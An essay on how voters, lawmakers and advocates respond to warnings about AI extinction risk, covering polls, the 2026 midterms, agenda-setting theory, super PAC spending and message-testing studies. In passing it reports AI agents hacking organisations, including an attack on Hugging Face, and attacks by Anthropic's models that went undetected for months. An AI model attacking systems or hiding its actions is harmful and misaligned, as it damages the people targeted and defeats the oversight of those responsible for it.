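A "near zero" score on Google Trends can be misleading because scores are relative and don't show the number of searches. Google Trends calculates a term's share of all searches in each period, sets the highest point on the chart to 100 and scales everything else to match. Suppose people search for "AI extinction" 2,000 times in an ordinary week and 8,000 times in the busiest one. If total searches stay constant, a chart of this term alone rises from 25 to 100. If the chart also includes a product name that peaks at 4 million searches, the busiest week for "AI extinction" scores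 0.2 and the line looks flat.

A low line therefore means that a phrase was rare compared with the highest point on the same chart, not that nobody was interested. Frightened people may also use other words, such as "will AI kill us". Changes in a single phrase over time are more informative. The increase for "AI regulation" in August 2025 is some evidence that stories about identifiable victims got people to look for solutions, but it doesn't show that warnings about extinction never could. Visits to Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI reached a record a year later.

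### Why worry doesn't become a priority

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the public's limited response to extinction warnings: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own experience. Several of these researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, and the explanations support their recommendation to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction.

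The idea that people avoid thinking about death doesn't fit the polls very well. If people dismissed extinction to protect themselves from anxiety, fewer should agree that AI could threaten humankind. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read headlines about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Avoidance could still explain why people admit the fear to a pollster and then try not to think about it.

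The lack of a personal connection is a more plausible explanation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for competition from foreign workers, 73 percent for large corporations and 60 percent for illegal immigration. More people were afraid for American jobs than for the future of humankind, although the danger to humankind would be far worse.

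Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, has both fears. He told the Associated Press about the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everybody, but said his main concern was losing his job. He could imagine self-driving trucks going up and down Interstate 35 day and night. He said of where AI was heading, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

His last remark suggests another explanation, that people don't prioritize a problem they think nobody they vote for can fix. Navigator Research found that 44 percent of Americans trust neither party on AI or aren't sure which one to trust, compared with 26 percent on jobs and the economy and 20 percent on immigration. A voter who can't tell which candidate would make AI safer has little reason to base her vote on it, however worried she is.

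AI is also useful to many of the people who worry about it. By October 2026, 56 percent of Americans used it every week, up 7 points from December. About a third of those who disliked it also used it weekly. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people asked it about their health and household budgets. AI's usefulness probably matters less than the lack of a trusted party, since people also drive every day while worrying about the climate, but it may make a slowdown seem like a bigger loss to them.

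Feuds between AI executives are a less likely explanation. In early October, 83 percent of Americans were hearing news about AI, yet 65 percent weren't familiar with Sam Altman, who had won a widely reported trial that spring, and 83 percent weren't familiar with Dario Amodei, who had called for an industry slowdown less than a month before the survey. People who don't know these men are very unlikely to have been distracted from extinction risk by their feuds. Elon Musk is much better known, but he is also famous for cars, rockets and politics.

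A simpler explanation, in line with Wlezien's formula, may be enough for many voters. Someone can think the government is handling AI terribly and still give more weight to the rent she has to pay every month than to a disaster that may never happen.

### What voters said in the midterms

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted in the first national elections since that autumn's warnings. In CNN's voter poll, 23 percent called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33 percent called them a major factor, for a total of 56 percent. Only 7 percent had called the issue a priority eleven months earlier. But the totals for corruption and the cost of living were each about 90 percent. Voters could call as many issues important as they liked, as in the polls near the top of the table.

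These are early estimates. CNN combined interviews at polling places with tens of thousands of interviews from the preceding weeks, and planned to adjust the results to match the official count, according to iefimerida's *Οικονομία και διακυβέρνηση Τραμπ στο επίκεντρο της δυσαρέσκειας των ψηφοφόρων* (2026). The adjustment might move the total by a few points, but it can't separate answers about AI from answers about data centres.

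That is the main reason the poll measures concern about extinction so poorly. Of every 100 voters, 56 gave one of the top two answers. That figure would be the same whether 40 of them were thinking of electricity bills, 12 of jobs and 4 of extinction, or 10 were thinking of bills, 10 of jobs and 36 of extinction.

Evidence on opposition to data centres makes the first version more likely. Local critics complain that the buildings are loud, lower property values, use a lot of water and raise utility bills, according to PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports that the share of Americans who opposed a data centre in their own community rose from 32 percent in December 2025 to 58 percent in September 2026. Their biggest concern about data centres was higher energy costs (44 percent), followed by the use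 of scarce water (38 percent).

This growing opposition could also explain part of AI's 14-point rise in Navigator Research's list of priorities. Ten of those points came after August, which is consistent with a reaction to the hacking by AI agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation. But candidates were also campaigning on data centres in those months, and someone who wanted Congress to stop one near her home might well have chosen "artificial intelligence" from the list.

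Concern about data centres also overlaps with concern about the cost of living. In Georgia, the main electricity company had raised its rates six times in two years, and a typical household was paying $175 a month, according to AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). The company wanted to spend $15 billion on more generating capacity, mostly to supply data centres. In November 2025, voters there replaced two Republicans on the state's utility commission with Democrats, one of whom had campaigned on the rate increases. A Georgian angry about her electricity bill could truthfully tell a pollster a year later that both the cost of living and data centres were crucial to her vote, even though her only complaint was about the bill and not about AI escaping human control.

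Calling an issue crucial also doesn't show which side a voter is on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed having a data centre in their community, but earlier in the year more people had expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. Someone who wanted a data centre for the tax revenue could have called the issue crucial too.

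The same article gives the best evidence that the vote was about more than bills. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed data centres. Voters who thought AI would help society were more open to having one nearby. Some people may therefore oppose data centres as a way to oppose AI, though living near a noisy data centre could also turn people against AI. Voters who said AI did "more harm than good" could also have been thinking of lost jobs or fake videos as easily as extinction.

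News reports tend to merge AI with data centres. CBS News described "AI data centers" as a major factor for over half of voters, without giving a separate figure for AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the effect on key races to opposition to data centres, though many people who see only the headline will assume the backlash was against AI in general. Even a survey of senior congressional staff in April 2026 combined the two. Only 6 percent expected "artificial intelligence/data centers" to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

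Pew's October survey asked about AI and data centres separately. It found that AI was very important to 44 percent of voters, and that 61 percent disliked leaders who supported building data centres near them. That is an improvement, but "artificial intelligence" still covers jobs, schools, fake videos and extinction. A pollster could learn much more by asking everyone who calls AI very important to say in their own words what worries them.

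## What gets the attention of lawmakers?

Most American voters worry about AI, but few rank it as their top issue. Lawmakers can have different priorities from their voters. A senator can spend a year on a subject that hardly any of her voters would name as a priority, because she sits on the relevant committee or because a colleague keeps raising it. She can also ignore a subject that worries most of them if she expects other issues to decide their votes.

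Politicians have too little time to follow every problem. *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* (Senninger and Seeberg, 2024) describes four kinds of information that may help them choose: public concern, attention from rival parties, news stories and statistics. Existential risk from AI is unusual in having almost no statistics. A minister can look up this year's figures to see whether burglary is getting worse, but nobody publishes a comparable annual measure of existential risk from AI.

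### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government in the late 1970s to find out why some subjects got onto its agenda and others didn't. In a 1984 book, he described three *streams* that run largely independently of one another:

- *Problems* are conditions that people in government have decided somebody should do something about, often after an accident or an alarming statistic.
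- *Policies* are proposals, which specialists may work on for years before anyone in power wants them.
- *Politics* covers elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

When the three come together, a *policy window* opens, and someone with a proposal ready has a chance to get it adopted. Windows usually close quickly, so a person who starts drafting when one opens may be too late.

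A Senate bill from September 2026 shows how this might work for AI. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that on 10 September, sources told Semafor that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill, largely because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The resignation, after a summer of hacking by AI agents, supplied the problem. Coxon had announced it only two days earlier, too recently for the senators to have written a serious bill from scratch, so they were probably using older proposals. The politics also looked favourable, since Klobuchar is a Democrat, Cruz and Thune are Republicans, and Thune, as majority leader, has more control than any other senator over what reaches a vote. Four days later, President Trump called the danger a hoax. That made the politics harder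 for the two Republicans, although the problem and the available proposals had not changed.

Kingdon's model is easier to apply afterwards than to test, because someone who already knows whether a law passed can either find a problem, a proposal and favourable politics or say that one of them was missing. The sources' account of the senators' motives may also be too simple, because people promoting a bill have a reason to connect it with the week's biggest story.

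### Focusing events

Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, studied how events such as earthquakes and oil spills affect what Congress discusses. He defines a *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that worse could follow, with the harm concentrated in a particular place or group. The public and policymakers also learn about it at almost the same time, so officials have little chance to play it down before others ask questions.

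The AI hacking incidents of 2026 meet most of these conditions. In a letter asking the Speaker of the House for hearings, published by Rep. Casar's office, lawmakers suggested that the incidents might be a "canary in the coal mine" for much more serious problems. But they also complained that Anthropic had failed to detect its models' attacks for months. Unlike oil on a beach, the attacks were invisible to Congress and the public until companies disclosed them. A company disclosing its own accident could choose a busy news day, though there is no evidence that any of these companies did.

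An event can also focus attention without leading a committee to schedule a hearing. In a Common Dreams article, Paul Williams, who runs the Center for Public Enterprise, complained that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. He said the committee's top priority was a bill on college sports.

### Whose attention do members of Congress follow?

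Surveys can show that voters and politicians care about the same subjects, but monthly polls are too infrequent to show which group took up a subject first. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, used daily Twitter data instead. They collected 651,116 tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014 and tens of millions from the public. They sampled about 25,000 users from the general public and 10,000 supporters of each party, defined as people who followed at least three of its members of Congress and none from the other party. They also sampled 10,000 people who followed a major news outlet and called this group the attentive public.

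The researchers used software to sort the tweets by subject and kept 46 political issues, such as gun violence and student debt. They estimated how a rise in each group's attention to an issue predicted the other groups' later attention to it, accounting for what the main news outlets were tweeting. Each figure in the table is the predicted extra attention from members of Congress, in percentage points, added up over the 15 days after a group went from giving an issue none of its attention to giving it 10 percent for one day.

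| Group whose attention rose | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | 3 | 3 |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 |
| The attentive public | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| The general public | 2 | 1.5 |

Members of Congress followed the public more than they led it. For example, when Republican members gave an issue 10 points more attention, their supporters later gave it only about 1.25 points more.

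Barberá and colleagues conclude that members respond mainly to their supporters and hardly at all to the general public. That sounds too strong given the table, where the figures for the general public are at least half as large as those for supporters. But most people tweet about politics so little that a rise of 10 points among the general public would be extraordinary. Supporters' attention rises and falls much more, so in practice it gives members more to respond to.

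The study can't show that the public caused members to change what they talked about. Both may have been reacting to the same event, which voters can tweet about immediately while a senator's staff are still agreeing on the wording of her statement.

AI was not among the 46 issues. If the pattern holds for AI, the growing worry among liberal Democrats should affect what Democratic lawmakers talk about more than the same amount of worry spread evenly across the country would.

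### What Congress took from the public debate on AI

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) applied similar methods to AI. Schiff collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He searched them for words associated with three frames: innovation and the economy, ethics, and competition with other countries.

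In a week when the public's tweets about AI were one standard deviation more frequent than usual, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets on the subject than their average of 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. A rise of one standard deviation in Congress's tweets predicted only 2.4 percent more tweets from the public.

Public tweets that framed AI in terms of innovation predicted 20 percent more congressional tweets with the same frame. The increases for ethics (13 percent) and competition (4 percent) were not statistically significant. Schiff concludes that policymakers may listen to the public on AI only when the subject is the economy.

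That conclusion needs more evidence. The estimates are 0.46 extra tweets a week for innovation and 0.26 for ethics. The *p*-values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.35 on each, so the true effects could easily be the same. People who use the hashtag #AI are also more likely to work in technology than the average voter.

Over the three years, the share of tweets about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost zero to around half in Congress, but only from 5 or 6 percent to about 8 percent among the public. Members of Congress evidently became interested in the ethics of AI without much prompting from people on Twitter. But their interest did not necessarily change policy. *Looking through a policy window*, another study of AI on the US federal agenda, found that advocates of AI ethics had been remarkably successful at getting attention, but that their ideas had been added to a strategy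 still built around economic and geopolitical goals.

All these tweets were posted before ChatGPT's release, when few people in Congress were talking about extinction from AI. An "AI safety" frame became popular only later, so Schiff's figures can't show whether lawmakers follow the public in using it.

### Stories or expert information?

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment in which a think tank on AI policy emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. The experiment randomly varied whether an email told a story, offered expert information or, as a control, only described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as either an ethical matter or a matter of technological competition. According to Schiff and Schiff's article *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*,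 one of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links and sign-ups for a webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition, which is some evidence against the idea that lawmakers care only about the economic side of AI.

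These percentages are relative to the control group. If 10 in 100 offices responded to the control email, a story would bring in about 3 more responses per 100 offices. If only 1 in 100 did, a campaigner would need to email about 300 offices to gain one extra response. A response could also be a single click by an assistant. Campaigners on extinction risk also can't tell a true story like that of Robert Williams, who spent time in custody, because human extinction hasn't happened.

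### Private briefings

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to ban the development of superintelligence, asks lawmakers for a meeting, tells them that AI could cause human extinction, and asks for their public support. ControlAI (2026) claims that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 and that many of them had never heard of the danger before.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that 125 parliamentarians in the United Kingdom had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, 16 months after it began its outreach with no contacts. About three of its staff worked on this. About half of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign. The post discloses a conflict of interest, as it was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded.

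The conversion rate probably overstates how well the method works, because politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are likely to be more open-minded about it than those who ignore the email. The signatories include 93 members of the Commons and Lords, only about 6 percent of the two Houses.

Signing the statement also commits a politician to less than a reader might assume. It says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives have stated that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A sceptic could sign that, because it only reports what those people said. The statement does assert that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but it says the government has already promised that regulation. The 125 signatures are therefore good evidence that the politicians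 support regulation, but weaker evidence that they think AI might kill everyone.

Still, briefings seem to have worked much better than public pressure. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 signatures, or one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have made some politicians more willing to accept a meeting.

Two debates in the House of Lords followed the briefings. In March 2026 a group of MPs also proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs sponsored the amendment, and the Commons had not considered it by early May.

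ControlAI has much less access to government ministers. British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers control most of the parliamentary time for new laws, so persuading one minister may matter more than persuading dozens of backbenchers.

ControlAI reports giving more than 100 briefings to members of the US Congress and their staff. Canada may better show what briefings can do. A single ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers there in nine months, and parliament held a series of hearings on superintelligence at which ControlAI's leaders testified.

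In September 2026, leaders of AI laboratories warned the UN Security Council about AI, and the White House reached a voluntary accord on AI with the industry. Such an accord can start without a vote in Congress, so it doesn't depend on legislators' attention. It may even reduce that attention by giving them reason to believe someone else is dealing with the problem.

### What happens in hearings

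Nobody seems to have published a count of the congressional hearings or speeches that mention extinction or loss of control over AI. Such a count would be hard to do well, partly because a hearing's title may not show that the subject came up. Judging by its title, the House committee hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", held on 25 June 2025, was about competition with China. But the committee's top Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from the film *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control (U.S. Congress, 2025).

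*Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who called a congressional hearing the most serious discussion Congress had ever had of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Dusty Johnson, a Republican member, who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

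Lawmakers who are frightened of AI may not want the same policies as the people warning them. Krishnamoorthi turned immediately from the rogue army to China's push to dominate the technology. Someone worried about extinction might conclude that both countries should slow down, but fear of China might lead a person to want America to go faster. Counting mentions would not distinguish between these concerns.

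Lawmakers can also believe in a danger and still think they can't prevent it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often called AI development unavoidable and argued that laws to limit its spread were neither possible nor desirable. William Dally of Nvidia said the "genie is already out of the bottle". According to the study, this testimony affected how senators saw their own role. Transcripts can't show what the senators would have thought without it, and the senators also heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

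Extinction also competes with other worries about AI for lawmakers' attention. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, describes a 2026 roundtable where one House member asked about federal workers who give chatbots sensitive data and another about pornographic images of real people. A third feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill somebody, and a fourth raised energy use and the war with Iran. Elsewhere in Congress that day, members were debating the war, government surveillance and funding for the Department of Homeland Security.

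### Campaign money in 2026

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence what the next Congress does about AI. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its large donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), it has significant backing from Anthropic, though Anthropic says its donations to an associated nonprofit may not go towards elections.

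AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to the count Stan cites. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in official records that the two super PAC networks spent most of the money, $50.7 million, on primaries. Before the final week, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The networks' advertisements largely avoided the subject of AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Smaller groups did advertise about it. Guardrails Alliance criticised candidates of both parties for their positions on AI, and Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans' record. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted to ban superintelligence, but he tied the subject to jobs and the cost of living.

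The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost. In the general election, Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

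### Why the results don't isolate the effect of AI

Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, so their party may have mattered more than their position on AI. Andrews's nickname for Graham was about data centres, which many voters dislike because of the effect on electricity bills.

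The New York primary is also hard to interpret. Leading the Future could say that it defeated Bores despite being outspent nearly two to one. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could reject Bores without rejecting regulation.

Success rates are also misleading, because Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats. If a network supports 20 candidates who are certain to win and 5 in close races, of whom 2 win, it can announce that 22 of its 25 candidates won, even though it may not have changed any result. A network could measure the effect of AI as an issue by running ads about it in randomly chosen districts.

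Money can affect lawmakers' attention even if it doesn't affect voters. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, describes a field experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet with members who had donated to campaigns. The organisation told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and this made it easier for those visitors to see senior officials. Super PACs can't give money to candidates, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

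However, they can punish candidates. According to an analysis by the watchdog Public Citizen that Sledge describes, both networks are part of a new type of super PAC modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. These super PACs raise a huge sum, use it against politicians who want unwelcome regulation, and support those who don't. A state legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI safety bill now knows that the industry's allies spent $8.1 million against a man who sponsored one, and that he lost even though his supporters spent more.

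## What does the evidence imply for advocates?

Both networks of super PACs spent millions of dollars on advertisements that mostly avoided the subject of AI. A small organisation that wants laws to prevent extinction can't afford that, so it has to choose its words more carefully, starting with whether to mention extinction.

### Four strategies

One strategy is to lead with concrete harms, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, make the fullest case for it. They argue that when voters don't rank an issue highly, organised interests mostly decide what happens to it, and that the technology industry is very well organised on AI. In their view, someone therefore has to make AI a higher priority for voters, which is easier with subjects people already care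 about. They also expect some of the resulting laws to reduce catastrophic risks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares prefer to state the danger directly, as in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by MIRI, the research institute where both men work, Soares argues that if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful. Another argument for being direct is that a legislator who has heard only about chatbots and teenagers has no reason to restrict an experimental system that no teenager will ever use.

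Advocates can also prepare proposals for the next focusing event. This suits a small organisation, because drafting a bill costs much less than advertising and most people would be persuaded by the event itself. But the strategy depends on an accident that frightens people and still leaves time to pass a law.

The last strategy is to use a current controversy to introduce a safety point, as xAI's critics did in July 2025 when they raised its missing safety report. The controversy already has an audience, which advocates can reach for free. The evidence for this strategy is a few famous episodes. One risk of using it is that a group that raises safety only when Elon Musk is in trouble may convince his admirers that safety is an excuse for attacking him.

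### A test of 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans from online panels. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The researchers kept the messages similar in length and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

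The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), which prevents people from calling everything important. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message chosen as most and least compelling equally often scores zero.

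Messages about jobs did best, and those about children did nearly as well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often chose messages on the other three themes as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest of all. In the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the lowest theme "across all demographics".

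Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 60 ÷ 18), so the scores for these 18 sentences are fairly precise. The scores for the six themes are much less certain, because only three sentences represented everything an advocate could say about each subject. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered its theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. A better set of sentences might also have raised the score for existential risk.

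The ranking also doesn't show how many people would act. Imagine that Anna would sign a petition after reading any one of the messages, but Ben wouldn't sign even after reading all 18. Both find the jobs messages most compelling and the extinction messages least compelling, so they give identical answers. If everyone were like Ben, the jobs messages would still rank first, but nobody would sign the petition.

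Ben's attitude to jobs may be fairly typical. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely saw the threat to it as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may be a better campaign theme, even though jobs scored higher, because a parent can't protect a child from a dangerous chatbot by retraining.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes another experiment that gives further reason for caution about warning of job losses. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They told three randomly chosen groups that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. The warnings barely changed support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. Only the 2060 date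 significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable. The experiment tested the effect of timing, so a message about a particular factory or profession might do better.

The organisations behind the message test work on the kind of campaign their paper recommends, and a win for the extinction message would have been awkward for them. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it may be out of date. The test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the extinction message might not finish last if someone repeated the test now.

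### Do direct warnings change minds?

Studies of people who have just read or watched a warning about extinction are more encouraging for the direct approach. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about such risks, showed 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos, with 50 people per item. Before and after seeing it, participants ranked three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the risk from AI and rated their concern about it from 0 to 10.

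After an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, 48 percent of readers showed more awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction, and their average estimate of the risk rose by 11 percentage points, the largest rise for any item. An article in *The Economist* increased awareness in 52 percent of readers, and two Fox News items did so in about 30 percent. Average concern rose after every item, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points.

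These numbers probably overstate the effect an article has in ordinary life. Someone who has just read about extinction from AI will naturally think of AI when asked to list possible causes of extinction. The Observatory describes no control group that read about something else, and it asked its questions right after people finished reading. With 50 people per item, the difference between 52 and 48 percent is two readers. The safest conclusion is that Yudkowsky's uncompromising article didn't put readers off, at least not immediately.

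A Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a similar effect on its audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent among the 89 people who answered both surveys. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 percent lowered it. People who attend such an event are unusually willing to consider the book's argument, so a campaign shouldn't expect the same result from the general public.

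Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested warnings on people who hadn't sought them out. They gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterwards, readers thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong, with the data about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. The ratio for the second was 37. The results were inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI.

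Readers answered the same question about society before and after reading, but different questions about safety testing, so some of their loss of faith in testing could come from the wording. If the loss is real, it could be a problem for advocates, many of whom want governments to require safety tests. A reader who concludes that tests don't work may support a ban instead or give up on regulation altogether.

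Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments provide stronger evidence. Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so direct warnings can change beliefs, at least briefly. This is compatible with the MaxDiff result, because a person can believe a warning and still find a message about her children more compelling. None of these studies measured how many people then wrote to a legislator.

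### Adding a real incident

Advocates can also combine concrete harms and extinction in the same message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes tests of such scripts on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part.

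In the first round, in July 2026, the script began with present problems and then warned of catastrophe, citing Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering to them.

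This suggests that advocates can still use a focusing event weeks later, because many people will have missed it. It also suggests that they could combine the four strategies by starting with a familiar harm, describing a real incident, explaining what could come next and ending with specific laws.

The comparison between the rounds does not isolate the effect of the incident, however, because Engagious made other changes, any of which might have helped. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users hadn't believed about themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanising. It also added an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up films such as *2001* and *Terminator*. Focus groups are also small, and Engagious' summary gives no scores, so "sizable" is its own description of the effect.

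The most useful result for advocates may be that participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy.

### What a dollar buys

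Persuasive messages also have to reach people at a reasonable cost. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to measure the cost-effectiveness of YouTube videos, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for health programmes. They multiply the minutes people spend watching by three scores: how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches the donor's values. They then divide the result by the cost, including the value of unpaid work.

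They estimate that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying to promote an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement buys about the same, or 24 if each American viewer is counted as three average people.

Much of the channels' advantage can come from the evaluator's scores. Suppose a ten-minute video costs $5,000 to make and gets 100,000 views, and the average viewer watches a third of it. It produces about 67 minutes of viewing per dollar, eight times as many as the promotion. If the evaluator judges its audience to be four times as valuable as average, that judgment alone raises the figure to 267.

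The basic data are disputed too. One creator whose short videos had scored 18 replied that the score should be 389, because the estimate had undercounted how long people watched and overstated his costs. Abramovitch defended the higher costs, which included work the creator had done before he received any funding. Since a creator and his evaluators can differ by more than a factor of 20, donors shouldn't put much weight on small differences between channels.

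*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to Abramovitch and Chen, argues that viewing time is the wrong measure for advocates who want people to act. In the example above, each view costs 5 cents, so each contact with a legislator costs $50 if one viewer in 1,000 makes contact, but $1,000 if only one in 20,000 does. A channel with fewer viewers could easily be the better purchase, but advocates can't know without counting the contacts.

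### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about how a nuclear war affects ordinary people in Kansas. More than 100 million people watched it, nearly two-thirds of the viewing audience, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. No warning about AI has drawn as large an audience in one evening.

The film seems to have changed very few opinions. *Before and after the day after*, which puts the audience at over 80 million, reports on telephone surveys of random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening. Views on weapons and nuclear war did not shift noticeably. Messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups showed no sign of a new movement. The one surprising change was that the film helped President Reagan, as people rallied to their leader.

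A survey of this kind can miss changes that matter. If the researchers had interviewed 500 people before and 500 after, they would probably have missed a shift smaller than about 6 percentage points. Among 100 million viewers, a 5-point shift would be 5 million people. Some viewers may also have needed more time to think before changing their minds, and the controversy before the broadcast could have changed others' minds before the first interviews.

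Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, allowed more time by surveying households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They asked how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds and whether they thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They concluded that reports of the opinion polls had given the wrong impression of the film's impact. A film could make people think about nuclear war more often without changing which weapons they wanted, much as salience and concern changed differently for AI in 2026.

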